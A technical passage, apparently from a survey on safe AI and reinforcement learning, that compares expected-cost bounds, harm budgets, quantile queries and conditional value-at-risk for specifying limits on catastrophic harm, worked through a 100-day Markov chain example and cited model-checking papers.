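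*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a system can satisfy an expected-cost bound and still have a rare catastrophic run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot safety, notes that expected-cost constraints can't certify individual actions. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "expectation myopia", since many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophic failure. Its method treats any cost above the budget as equal to the budget, so all runs that exceed it count equally. This puts more emphasis on how often runs exceed the budget, but it ignores how severe the violations are, and accounting for severity is one of the main reasons to use an expectation. With a budget of 25, a catastrophe in the 100-day chain would count the same as 25 minor incidents.

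A guarantee that holds "with high probability" can be easy to misread. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy their algorithm selects during learning has an expected cost of at most $d$. The probability is over the randomness in learning and in sampling possible models. It doesn't mean that a fraction $1-2\delta$ of runs stay within $d$, and their appendix states that the constraint is not a guarantee for every run. They tested the algorithm on a remote-controlled race car, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. A limit on the average cost would permit an occasional violent crash if enough other drives had no collisions.

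A limit on total expected cost also averages across time, so a policy can be unusually dangerous at one step if it is careful enough at others. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules this out by limiting the expected cost at each step separately. Each limit still averages over possible outcomes, so it can allow a small probability of a very large loss.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) goes further by checking every action before the agent takes it. A filter sets a limit for each step by dividing the unspent budget by the number of steps left, lowers that limit in heavy or changing traffic, and replaces any action whose cost exceeds it. In four simulated driving environments, this reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The filter needs a safe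 fallback action and a cost that it can calculate in advance, which in these tests was based on the distance to other vehicles. In the 100-day chain, it could calculate only the expected cost in advance, which is 0.11 every day, so a limit of 0.12 per day would allow every day, including the day of the catastrophe.

Limiting expected harm makes more sense when the situation repeats often. A company that runs thousands of independent delivery robots for years will see total damage close to the expected total, so it is sensible to limit that expectation. The limit makes less sense for a catastrophe that ends the run for everybody, because there are no later runs to balance the loss.

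### Putting a number on catastrophe

Nothing in the mathematics supports the chain's figure of 10,000 for a catastrophe, and the expected cost depends heavily on it.

| Cost assigned to the catastrophe | Expected cost over 100 days | Share due to the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10.99 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000.5 | 99.9% |

The system is the same in every row. A developer could therefore meet a limit of 5 by arguing that the catastrophe is only a tenth as bad as people had assumed. Assigning the catastrophe an infinite cost would not settle the argument, because every system with any chance of causing it would then have an infinite expected cost, whether that chance was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

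The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related failure in ordinary reward functions. An agent penalized 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more than that from other rewards, or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. The textbook recommends moving safety out of the reward and into a separate constraint. This stops the agent from trading collisions for task performance, but a constraint that adds collisions to other harms still needs a number for how bad each harm is.

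If the cost assigned to catastrophe is large, it dominates the expected total. At a cost of 1,000,000, raising the daily probability of a minor incident from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the total by only 5%, so the bound barely limits minor incidents. The total is also sensitive to errors in the probability of catastrophe, which is usually the hardest figure in the model to estimate. At the original cost of 10,000, a daily probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001 would raise the expected cost from 10.99 to about 100. With heavy-tailed losses, where the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases, a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average even if no arbitrary cost is assigned to catastrophe.

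A shared budget also allows a reduction in one kind of harm to offset an increase in another. With a limit of 11, a developer who eliminated minor incidents from the chain could let the probability of catastrophe rise from 0.0010 to 0.0011 and still pass. Separate budgets prevent this, but a budget for the catastrophe alone, counted as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, is a probability threshold.

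## Reachability within a cost budget

A cost budget applies to each run separately, whereas an expected-cost bound lets many harmless runs offset one very harmful run. The specification fixes a total cost and limits the probability that a run ends on the wrong side of it. The wrong side may be above or below that total, depending on what the cost measures, so two very different requirements have almost the same formula.

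### Resource budgets and harm budgets

The cost can measure a resource, such as computing power, money or the number of actions. The formula then limits the probability that the system reaches a harm state before it has used up the resource:

$$P_{\le p}\,[\,F_{\text{calls}\,\le\, r}\;\text{harm}\,].$$

A resource budget sets the horizon by resources used instead of time elapsed. Suppose an AI agent has a probability of $10^{-8}$ of causing a catastrophe each time it calls an outside tool, and it may make 100,000 calls. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 0.001, whether the agent makes those calls in a day or over a year. A 100-day horizon gives the same probability for an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day, but about 0.095 for a faster version that makes 100,000 calls a day. A resource budget therefore seems the better choice for software whose speed changes with every release.

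A cost budget works only if every risky action uses some of the resource. If a risky action used none, an agent could repeat it until harm occurred without exceeding the budget, so the worst-case probability of harm would be 1. Adding a step limit to the formula prevents this.

The cost can also measure harm itself. The total is then the accumulated harm $L$, and the requirement is $P(L > B) \le p$. To write this as a reachability formula, the modeller again needs a target that every run reaches, here labelled "end", and requires most runs to get there within the harm budget:

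$$P_{\ge 1-p}\,[\,F_{L\,\le\, B}\;\text{end}\,].$$

One can tell the two formulas apart by enlarging the budget. A larger resource budget makes the requirement stricter, because the system gets more opportunities to do harm, whereas a larger harm budget makes it looser.

The resource formula gives a meaningless answer when it is applied to harm costs. In the 100-day chain, $F_{L \le 3}\,\text{catastrophe}$ is true of runs that reach the catastrophe with an accumulated harm of at most 3. The catastrophe alone adds 10,000 to $L$, so no run does this, the probability is 0, and the system passes at any threshold. If the model adds the 10,000 only after the run has entered the catastrophe state, the answer is about 0.001. The actual probability that $L$ exceeds 3 is about 0.019.

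### The reward-bounded until operator

Both formulas use an operator that goes back to Andova, Hermanns and Katoen (2004), in *Discrete-Time Rewards Model-Checked*, who extended PCTL to models with rewards. Their version of "until" can carry a limit on accumulated reward as well as a limit on steps:

$$\varphi\;U^{\le T}_{\le r}\;\psi.$$

A run satisfies this if it reaches a state where $\psi$ holds within $T$ steps, $\varphi$ holds in every state before that, and the cost accumulated on the way is at most $r$. As in PCTL, $F$ is the special case in which $\varphi$ is always true. If every step costs 1, the cost limit is a step limit, so the step-bounded formulas used for plain probability thresholds are also a special case.

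Papers differ in where they attach the cost. *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, by Haase and Kiefer, attaches it to each random outcome, which is a pair of a next state and a cost. This suits the 100-day chain, because a harmless day and a minor incident lead to the same state at different costs. The chain therefore doesn't need the extra states that PRISM would require.

### Adding a counter to the state

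The traditional way to compute these probabilities is to unfold the model. The modeller adds a counter for the cost so far, which turns each state $s$ into $B+1$ copies, $(s,0), (s,1), \dots, (s,B)$. A single extra state represents all runs that have exceeded the budget, since the size of the excess doesn't matter. This reduces the budget problem to an ordinary reachability problem, which the recursion for harm states solves.

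For the 100-day chain it's easier to count downwards. Let $v_\ell(b)$ be the probability of exceeding the budget when $\ell$ days remain and $b$ units are left. For any $b$ from 0 to 9,999,

$$v_\ell(b) = 0.98999\,v_{\ell-1}(b) + 0.01\,v_{\ell-1}(b-1) + 0.00001,$$

with $v_0(b) = 0$ and $v_\ell(-1) = 1$. The three terms represent a harmless day, a minor incident and a catastrophe, which breaks any budget below 10,000. With one day to go and nothing left to spend, the probability is 0.01001. With two days to go and one unit left, it is 0.00012, mostly from the chance of an incident on both days. After 100 passes the values are as follows.

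| Harm budget $B$ | Probability that $L$ exceeds $B$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.634 |
| 1 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0015 |
| 10 to 9,999 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 |

(The last row needs a slightly different recursion, because a catastrophe alone no longer exceeds the budget. It counts the runs that had at least one minor incident before the catastrophe.)

The budget determines which kind of harm the bound mainly limits. At $B = 3$, runs with four or more minor incidents account for 0.018 of the 0.019 probability of exceeding the budget, and a catastrophe counts the same as four minor incidents. For budgets between 10 and 9,999, the bound is effectively a probability threshold on the catastrophe. This long flat stretch is easy to misread, because a plot that stops at a budget of 50 levels off at 0.001 without showing how harmful the runs over budget are.

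### Getting the whole curve without unfolding

Unfolding is manageable for a budget of 3, but the number of states grows in proportion to the budget. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, measured the effect on standard case studies. Unfolding one communication protocol model with a time budget of 630 units increased it from about 0.4 million states to 207 million, and building it took 826 seconds instead of 1. Several other models exceeded the 30-minute limit.

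Their simplest alternative works through the budget one unit at a time. It assumes that every step costs 0 or 1, which loses no generality for whole-number costs because the modeller can replace a step of cost 5 with five steps of cost 1. The algorithm first finds the highest probability of reaching the target from each state at no cost. It then raises the budget to 1. Once a run spends that unit, its remaining budget is zero, and the algorithm has already computed the probabilities for that case. It treats them as fixed numbers and solves an ordinary reachability problem for the zero-cost steps before the unit is spent. The results for a budget of 1 then serve as the fixed numbers for a budget of 2, and so on up to $B$.

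The algorithm needs only the results for the previous budget, so its memory use doesn't grow with $B$. It also computes the answer for every smaller budget. If the policy is fixed, this gives the cumulative distribution function up to $B$, and any quantile in that range, in roughly the memory that a model checker needs for the expected cost alone.

Hahn and Hartmanns also tried two algorithms that first transform the model so that every remaining step costs exactly 1, which turns a cost budget into a step limit. One of them removes states and combines the transitions through them. On a model of four processes trying to reach agreement, this algorithm took about 18 seconds, compared with 222 for the unit-by-unit algorithm. On the largest protocol model, it ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the unit-by-unit algorithm finished in 50 seconds.

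The running time still depends on $B$, because the unit-by-unit algorithm needs one round for each unit of budget. The catastrophe in the 100-day chain would become a sequence of 10,000 steps, but for a budget of 3, the modeller can reduce the catastrophe's cost to 4 without changing the answer. The algorithm handles only one limit, so the chain's state also needs a day counter to enforce the 100-day limit.

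### Why the policy has to remember what it has spent

A policy can minimise expected cost using only the current state and, with a finite horizon, the number of steps left. It can ignore costs already incurred, because they add the same amount to every option. With a budget, the policy also has to account for those costs. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* gives a small example with a budget of 5. The system first incurs a cost of 1 or 3, each with probability ½. It then chooses between an action that costs exactly 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6, again with equal probability.

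If the first cost is 1, the predictable action brings the total to 4, which is within the budget. If the first cost is 3, the predictable action brings the total to 6, which is over the budget, so only the gamble can keep the total within it. A policy that chooses this way stays within the budget with probability ¾. A policy that ignores the first cost can't do better than ½, even if it picks its action at random.

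The example also shows how a budget can conflict with other ways of measuring harm. Always taking the predictable action gives an expected cost of 5 and a worst case of 6. The policy that is best for the budget has an expected cost of 5.25 and a worst case of 9. It takes the less predictable action exactly when it has already done more harm than usual, which is undesirable in a safety-critical system. Using the budget early can also create more ways to get around the bound.

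An example in Hahn and Hartmanns has a similar structure, except that the target is desirable. One option reaches the target at no cost with probability 0.25. Another reaches it with probability 0.2 and otherwise costs one unit and lets the system choose again. With a budget of 0, the first option is better. With a budget of 1, the best strategy is to try the second option and then the first if that fails, which reaches the target with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

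Hahn and Hartmanns describe the curve of best probabilities as the distribution produced by a single optimal policy, but no such policy exists in their own example. The policy that reaches the target with probability 0.4 on a budget of 1 reaches it at zero cost with probability only 0.2, less than the 0.25 on the curve at budget 0. When choices are open, each point on the curve is the correct optimum for its own budget, but different points may belong to different policies. For a safety specification, this errs on the side of caution, because a worst-case curve for harm is at least as high at every budget as the curve of any policy left open, and each policy's curve may fall below it at some budget.

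### How hard the computation is

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* settles much of the question of how hard it is to decide whether a run stays within its budget with at least a given probability or, in decision processes, whether some policy achieves this.

| World model | Staying within a budget | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops | PP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Markov chain with loops | In PSPACE, PosSLP-hard | Polynomial time |
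| Decision process without loops | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| Decision process with loops | EXP-complete | Polynomial time |

"Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. PP contains the problems that a fast randomised program can answer correctly more than half the time, although the margin may be too small to detect by running the program repeatedly. PP includes all of NP, so even the easiest problem in the table probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit outputs a positive number, which can be difficult because a small circuit can produce a number with exponentially many digits. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP those solvable in exponential time. An EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

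The hardness results for models with loops depend on conditions that combine several limits, such as a cost of exactly 500. Haase and Kiefer proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard for a single upper limit in a decision process, but left open whether it is harder than that. The results for decision processes also hold when every policy must stay within the budget with the required probability.

These classifications often overstate the difficulty in practice, because they measure it against the number of digits in the input. A budget of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but the counter needs a million values. Running time is polynomial in the budget itself. If the specification counts harm in coarse units, so that the budget is a few hundred, the calculation is no harder than ordinary reachability on a model a few hundred times larger. The modeller should round each cost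 up in the conversion to coarser units, so that any error overstates the risk.

In *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (2016), Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey later improved the result for chains with loops. The cost and probability of a run depend only on how many times it uses each transition, not on the order. They found an efficient way to count the runs that use each transition the same number of times, which places the problem in the counting hierarchy, a subclass of PSPACE that researchers believe is strictly smaller.

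The "polynomial time" in the last column also applies only to the expected total cost until a run reaches its target. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that with a finite horizon written in binary, finding the best first action for an expected total is EXPTIME-complete (EXPTIME is another name for EXP). The corresponding problem for the probability of reaching a state is EXPTIME-hard. The difficulty again comes from measuring the horizon by its number of digits. A horizon of a billion steps takes 30 binary digits to write and a billion passes to compute. Expected cost remains easier to compute when the horizon is not enormous compared with the model. For an agent that acts once a second for 100 days, the computation takes 8.64 million passes, which is feasible for a small model.

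In probabilistic timed automata, which add real-valued clocks to decision processes, harm might build up at a rate that depends on the state, such as damage from a leak that is faster in some conditions than in others. Hahn and Hartmanns note that reachability within a budget for such costs is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every instance. Budgets on elapsed time, or on costs that arise only at separate events, remain decidable.

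### Several budgets at once

A single harm budget, like a single expected-cost bound, requires measuring every kind of harm on one scale. Using a separate budget for each kind avoids this. For the 100-day chain, a specification could limit the probability of more than three minor incidents to 0.02 and the probability of any catastrophe to 0.001. The chain meets both limits, with probabilities of about 0.018 and 0.0010.

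A single formula can also include budgets for different quantities. For example, a specification might combine a harm budget with a resource budget by limiting the probability that harm exceeds 3 during an agent's first 100,000 tool calls.

Unfolding works badly with several costs, because the size of the model can grow with the product of the budgets. Budgets of 1,000 and 10,000 would make the model up to ten million times larger. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) explains how Storm avoids building that model. The user attaches costs to actions or states, and the tool then runs a series of checks on the original, much smaller model. This extends the unit-by-unit idea to several costs. It saves a great deal of memory and often time, but the number of checks can still grow with the product of the budgets.

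When there are choices to make, the budgets may also conflict. Hensel and colleagues give the example of limits on time and energy. The best policy for time may waste energy, and vice versa, so finding each one separately doesn't show whether a single policy can meet both limits. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP*, address this by looking for Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

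For AI systems, the most important conflict is probably between harm and usefulness. A designer might ask whether some policy is certain to do at least a given amount of useful work while keeping cost within a given budget. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* proves that this question is EXP-complete, even though its only probability threshold is 1.

### Learning with chance constraints

All these methods need a world model with known probabilities. In reinforcement learning the agent has to estimate them, and researchers call a harm budget a chance constraint. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write it as

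$$P_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This limits the probability that the total exceeds $d$ to at most $\delta$. The total is discounted, as in many expected-cost constraints.

Their method also tracks the remaining budget. It cuts off the infinite sum where the rest can't exceed a small allowance, and subtracts that allowance from the budget. It then converts the reduced budget and the costs to whole units, rounding the budget down and each cost up. Rounding can therefore make the test reject a safe policy, but not accept an unsafe one. A recursion like the one for the 100-day chain then gives the probability of exceeding the budget from each combination of state, remaining budget and time.

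Because the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner draws the same number of sample transitions for each state and action, then forms a set of distributions for each pair that fit its samples reasonably well. At every step, the recursion uses the distribution in the set that makes a violation most likely. If every set contains the true distribution, the result is an upper bound on the true probability of violation. This bound holds for every policy under consideration at once, so the learner can use the same samples to choose a policy and to certify it.

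Lu and Yi prove that, for a fixed limit on the number of possible next states, the number of samples required is close to the lowest achievable in the worst case. They assume access to a planner that can solve the constrained problem but don't claim that it would be fast, so their theorem is consistent with the hardness results. The theorem covers only deterministic policies.

They tested the method on a simulated power network with 14 connection points and one battery. The cost was the severity of overloads on the lines, and the probability that the discounted total cost exceeded 0.3 had to be at most 0.15. A second learner had to keep the expected cost within $0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.045$, which guarantees the same probability limit by Markov's inequality. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the chance-constrained learner chose the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. The expected-cost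 learner returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000.

Even with perfect knowledge of the network, the best score under the expected-cost limit was only 0.2% lower than under the chance constraint. In exchange for this small advantage, the chance constraint admits policies with an average overload above 0.045. Its permitted violation probability of 0.15 is also far too high when the violation would be a catastrophe.

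A second algorithm from the same paper learns without estimating transition probabilities and validates the finished policy on fresh runs. If the measured violation rate is not below $\delta$ by a safety margin $\rho$, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy. The number of validation runs is proportional to $1/\rho^2$, and $\rho$ has to be smaller than $\delta$. For one constraint with $\delta = 0.001$, a margin of 0.0005 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 30 million runs. A test designed for rare events could need far fewer. About 3,000 independent runs without a violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 0.001. For a limit of one in a million, the same test would need about three million runs without a violation.

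## Quantile queries and tail averages

With a harm budget, the user chooses the budget and the model checker returns the probability of exceeding it. In a quantile query, the user instead fixes the probability, and the tool returns the smallest budget that achieves it. Ummels and Baier brought such queries into model checking after a joint project with operating-systems researchers, for whom this was the natural question. In one of their examples, the query returns the shortest time within which a process gets a shared resource with probability above 0.9, whatever order the system runs its processes in.

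For accumulated harm, the query is

$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,[\,F_{L\,\le\, ?}\;\text{end}\,].$$

In the 100-day chain, $L$ exceeds 3 with probability 0.019 and exceeds 4 with probability 0.0044. The smallest budget that holds in at least 99% of runs is therefore 4. In finance, this number is called the value-at-risk at the 99% level. Under the Basel Accord, value-at-risk influences how much capital banks must hold (Xia and Pan, 2025, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*).

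### The same test as a harm budget

Once a specification fixes both the probability $\tau$ and the budget $B$, a quantile bound and a harm budget accept exactly the same systems. Let $Q$ be the $\tau$-quantile, the smallest budget for which $P(L \le Q) \ge \tau$. The claim is that

$$Q \le B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(L \le B) \ge \tau.$$

Suppose $P(L \le B) \ge \tau$. Then $B$ is a sufficient budget, and since $Q$ is the smallest sufficient budget, $Q \le B$. Conversely, suppose $Q \le B$. Every run with harm of at most $Q$ also has harm of at most $B$, so $P(L \le B) \ge P(L \le Q) \ge \tau$. A smallest sufficient budget exists because the costs in a finite model can add up to only finitely many totals within the horizon.

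The condition $P(L \le B) \ge \tau$ is the same as the harm budget $P(L > B) \le p$ with $p = 1-\tau$. Ummels and Baier prove that the equivalence also holds for decision processes. There, the quantile is the smallest budget $B$ that meets this condition under every policy still allowed or, in the designer's version, under at least one.

The two queries differ only in the number they report. Suppose the limit is a budget of 5 at the 99% level, which the chain meets. The quantile query returns 4, one minor incident below the limit. The probability query returns 0.0015, less than a sixth of the 0.01 allowed. Someone who reads only the quantile might think the system was close to failing.

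A model checker without a quantile query can still compute the probability for each limit, and the quantile can be read from the resulting curve. Volk and colleagues run 41 queries for their board game, one for each limit from 0 to 40 rounds, and plot the highest probability of winning within each limit. The first limit at which the curve reaches 0.5, for example, is the smallest number of rounds within which some way of playing wins at least half the time.

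### How long a system may run

When the budget is a resource and the target is a harm state, a larger budget makes harm more likely, so the useful answer is the largest budget that is still acceptable. Ummels and Baier call this a maximising query:

$$P_{\le p}\,[\,F_{\text{days}\,\le\, ?}\;\text{catastrophe}\,].$$

If the system in the chain had no 100-day limit, the probability of a catastrophe within $r$ days would be $1-0.99999^r$. A threshold of $p = 0.001$ would then allow the system to run for 100 days, $p = 0.01$ for 1,005 days, and $p = 0.0001$ for 10 days. For the agent with a $10^{-8}$ probability of catastrophe per tool call, a threshold of 0.001 allows 100,050 calls. An operator can enforce such a limit directly by stopping the system when it reaches that number of days or calls.

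The formal definition is easy to misread because the value of a query can be a budget at which the system fails. Ummels and Baier let the budget be any real number and take the least upper bound of the acceptable ones. The bound of 0.001 holds for 100 days, and also for 100.9, since nothing new happens until day 101. The value of the query is therefore 101, but the system passes only for budgets strictly below 101. For a minimising query, such as the one for accumulated harm, a budget equal to the value passes.

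They also prove that every maximising query has the same value as a minimising one. As the budget grows, all policies keep the probability of harm at or below $p$ until some policy can push it above $p$. An algorithm that finds the smallest budget at which this happens therefore also finds the largest budget under which all policies stay within the limit.

*Trade-off Analysis Meets Probabilistic Model Checking* (Baier, Dubslaff and Klüppelholz, 2014) uses quantiles to compare cost with usefulness. One quantile is the smallest energy budget that achieves a given amount of useful work with probability 0.8. Another is the largest amount of work that a given energy budget achieves with that probability. The same approach could set a limit on tool calls. If an agent needs 40,000 calls to finish its task with probability 0.8, and the harm threshold allows at most 100,050, any limit between those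 numbers meets both requirements. If the agent needs 150,000 calls, no limit meets both.

A designer can treat the two requirements separately when each has to hold under every policy. If a single policy must meet both, overlapping ranges don't guarantee that one exists, so Baier and colleagues use a linear program to look for one at each budget.

### A greedy algorithm for probabilities 0 and 1

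Quantile queries are easiest when the probability is 0 or 1, for example when the budget must be sufficient with certainty. Ummels and Baier solve these with a method similar to Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. It gives each state the smallest sufficient budget, starting with 0 for the target states and infinity for all others. It then works through the finite budgets found so far, from the smallest up. For each budget $r$, it looks for states whose next step leads, with the required certainty, to states that need at most $r$. Such a state gets $r$ plus its own cost. (The full version also lets a run pass through states with no cost on the way.)

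Suppose state A costs 2 and leads to B or C with equal probability, B costs 1, C costs 5, and both lead to the end. The algorithm assigns B and C budgets of 1 and 5 straight away. If the budget has to be sufficient with probability 1, the algorithm assigns A a budget only when it reaches $r = 5$, because the run may go through C. That budget is $2 + 5 = 7$. If any probability above 0 is enough, it assigns A a budget of $2 + 1 = 3$ at $r = 1$.

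The number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the model but not on the size of the costs, so a catastrophe costing 10,000 requires no more operations than a minor incident. This is a big advantage over methods that count through the budget unit by unit. But the answer at probability 1 is the worst possible total, however unlikely it is. In the 100-day chain, that total is 10,099, from 99 minor incidents followed by a catastrophe on the last day. The probability of that run is about $10^{-203}$.

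### Searching for other quantiles

For probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, Ummels and Baier raise the budget one unit at a time, compute the best or worst probability for each budget, and stop when it crosses the threshold. If no budget is sufficient, this search never ends, so they first compute the probability $q$ of reaching the target with no budget at all. If the query asks for a probability above $p$ and $q$ is no higher than $p$, the answer is infinite. If $q$ is higher, they prove that the answer is at most

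$$k\,n\,c\,m^{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of states that a run may pass through, $c$ is the largest cost of a state, $m$ is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities, and $k$ grows with the logarithm of $1/(q-p)$. The bound holds because any state from which the target is still reachable has a route there that takes at most $n$ steps, costs at most $nc$ and has probability at least $m^{-n}$. Each further $nc$ units of budget give the run another chance to take such a route, so the probability of missing the target shrinks geometrically.

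Because $n$ is in the exponent, the search can take exponential time. With ten states, costs of at most 1 and probabilities in tenths, the ceiling is $k \times 10^{11}$. There is no such ceiling when the query requires a probability of at least $p$ under every policy and $p$ is exactly the lowest probability of ever reaching the target. Ummels and Baier give a small model in which the answer to such a query grows without limit as one transition probability approaches 1.

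Neither difficulty matters much for harm within a horizon. Every run reaches the end of the horizon, so $q = 1$ and the exceptional case can't occur for $\tau$ below 1. The total also can't exceed $T$ times the largest cost of a step, which is usually a far lower bound.

The search can be much faster for Markov chains, which involve no choices. If every cost is 0 or 1, a run that spends exactly $2r$ units must pass through some state at the moment it has spent $r$. We can therefore compute the probabilities for $2r$ from those for $r$ by summing over that state, and ten doublings take the budget from 1 to 1,024. Doubling combined with binary search takes time polynomial in the size of the chain and its largest single cost. When the costs are large numbers written in binary, the hardness results in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* carry over through the equivalence.

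A designer may want the policy with the smallest quantile. Xia and Pan start from any policy, compute its quantile and take the next smaller possible total. They then look for the policy most likely to stay at or below that total, with the remaining budget as part of the state. If that probability is at least $\tau$, the new policy has a smaller quantile and replaces the old one. Otherwise, the old policy is optimal. In a version for long-run costs, with 100 states and 100 actions, this method took 11 seconds. Checking every candidate value separately took 2,280 seconds and gave the same answer.

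### What lies beyond the quantile

In the 100-day chain, the quantile stays small up to very high levels and then jumps.

| Level $\tau$ | Quantile of $L$ | Tail average of $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 103 |
| 95% | 3 | 203 |
| 99% | 4 | 1,004 |
| 99.9% | 9 | 9,996 |
| 99.95% | 10,000 | 10,001 |

A catastrophe happens in slightly less than 0.1% of runs. A quantile at any level up to 99.9% excludes at least the worst 0.1% of runs, which include every catastrophe, so it depends only on the number of minor incidents. The 99.95% quantile excludes only the worst 0.05% of runs, which is too few to include every catastrophe, so its value is 10,000.

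The 99% quantile would still be 4 if the catastrophe cost 10 million instead of 10,000, or if its daily probability were six times as high. Meggendorfer (2022) writes in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* that value-at-risk in a sense considers the best outcomes and not the worst ones. In one of the paper's examples, the action with the best quantile keeps that rank however long its bad runs become, so a policy can concentrate its losses beyond the quantile without making the quantile worse.

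The jump also makes some quantiles very sensitive to small errors. Raising the daily probability of catastrophe from 0.00001 to 0.00001001 pushes the total probability just above 0.1%, and the 99.9% quantile goes from 9 to 10,000. It seems unwise to set $\tau$ near a jump, but a modeller who doesn't know the probability of catastrophe accurately won't know where the jump is.

### The tail average

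The tail average at level $\tau$, also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, is the mean of $L$ over the worst fraction $1-\tau$ of outcomes. At $\tau = 0$ it equals the expected cost, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst possible total.

With discrete costs, the worst 1% of outcomes usually doesn't end neatly between two values. In the chain, $L$ is above the 99% quantile of 4 in 0.44% of runs and exactly 4 in another 1.49%. Averaging only the runs above 4 covers less than half of the worst 1% and gives about 2,260. Including all the runs at 4 covers nearly 2% and gives about 520. The correct calculation takes all the runs above 4 and just enough of the runs at 4 to make up 1%. With $Q$ as the quantile,

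$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\Big(P(L>Q)\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid L>Q] + \big(1-\tau-P(L>Q)\big)\,Q\Big).$$

For the chain at the 99% level, the runs above 4 add 10.013 to the bracket and the share of runs at 4 adds 0.022. Dividing the sum by 0.01 gives a tail average of about 1,004, over 99% of which comes from the catastrophe.

Published definitions don't always take this care. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which covers electricity grids and reservoirs, first defines the tail average with a formula that counts every outcome equal to the quantile in full. That is correct for continuous distributions, but for a loss that is always exactly 1 it gives a 99% tail average of 100. The same paper also presents a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev that is correct in both cases:

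$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_{\eta}\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{1-\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

The minimum occurs at the quantile, so the designer doesn't have to find the quantile beforehand. In the chain, the formula gives 1,004.5 at $\eta = 3$, 1,003.6 at $\eta = 4$ and 1,004.1 at $\eta = 5$. It also brings the tail average close to an expected-cost problem. For a fixed $\eta$, the designer finds the policy with the lowest expected excess over $\eta$, which requires tracking the harm so far. The designer then repeats this for other values of $\eta$.

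The tail average changes smoothly with the daily probability, even where the quantile jumps. The small change in probability that raised the 99.9% quantile from 9 to 10,000 raises the 99.9% tail average only from 9,996 to about 10,000.

The tail average shares two weaknesses with the expected cost. It depends on the number assigned to the catastrophe, so a cost of 10 million would raise the 99% tail average to about a million. It is also hard to estimate from test runs. If 1,000 simulated runs of the chain contain no catastrophe, the worst ten will average between 4 and 5. One catastrophe would raise the estimate to about 1,004, and two would raise it to about 2,000.

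### Choosing policies by their tail average

For a fixed policy, the tail average follows from the distribution of $L$, which the methods for harm budgets already compute. Computing the tail average is harder when the policy is not fixed. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies this case for payoffs, where low values are bad. Its results also apply to losses if the sign is changed, so that the worst fraction $p$ of payoffs becomes the worst fraction $1-\tau$ of losses.

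One of their settings is weighted reachability, where a run's loss depends only on the final state it reaches. This suits a specification with several kinds of catastrophe, each with its own severity. They prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some policy meets given limits on the expected loss, the quantile and the tail average together. The quantile must equal the loss of one of the final states, so the algorithm tries each one. For each candidate, a linear program separates the worst share of the probability and checks the average loss within it.

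A policy that has to meet only one limit needs neither memory nor randomness, but a policy that has to meet two may need randomness. Suppose, in an example converted to losses, that the policy can choose between an action that always loses 5 and a gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The limits are 4 for the expected loss and 8 for the average of the worst 5%. The sure loss breaks the first limit and the gamble breaks the second, but a policy that picks the gamble with a probability between 0.25 and 0.3 meets both.

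| Policy | Expected loss | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always lose 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always gamble | 1 | 10 |
| Gamble with probability ¼ | 4 | 7.5 |

Only the random policy meets both limits, so the safety case depends on a random choice. The gamble has a much lower average loss, and the limit on the tail allows the policy to take it with a small probability.

Randomising between two actions can also give a worse tail average than either action alone. If the tail is the worst 20% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, both actions have a tail average of 5, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 6.25. The gamble's bad outcomes are still in the tail, and the rest of the tail now consists of losses of 5, where the gamble alone had losses of 0. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that the tail average of a mixture of losses is never lower than the weighted average of its parts'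 tail averages, so randomising doesn't help when there is only one limit.

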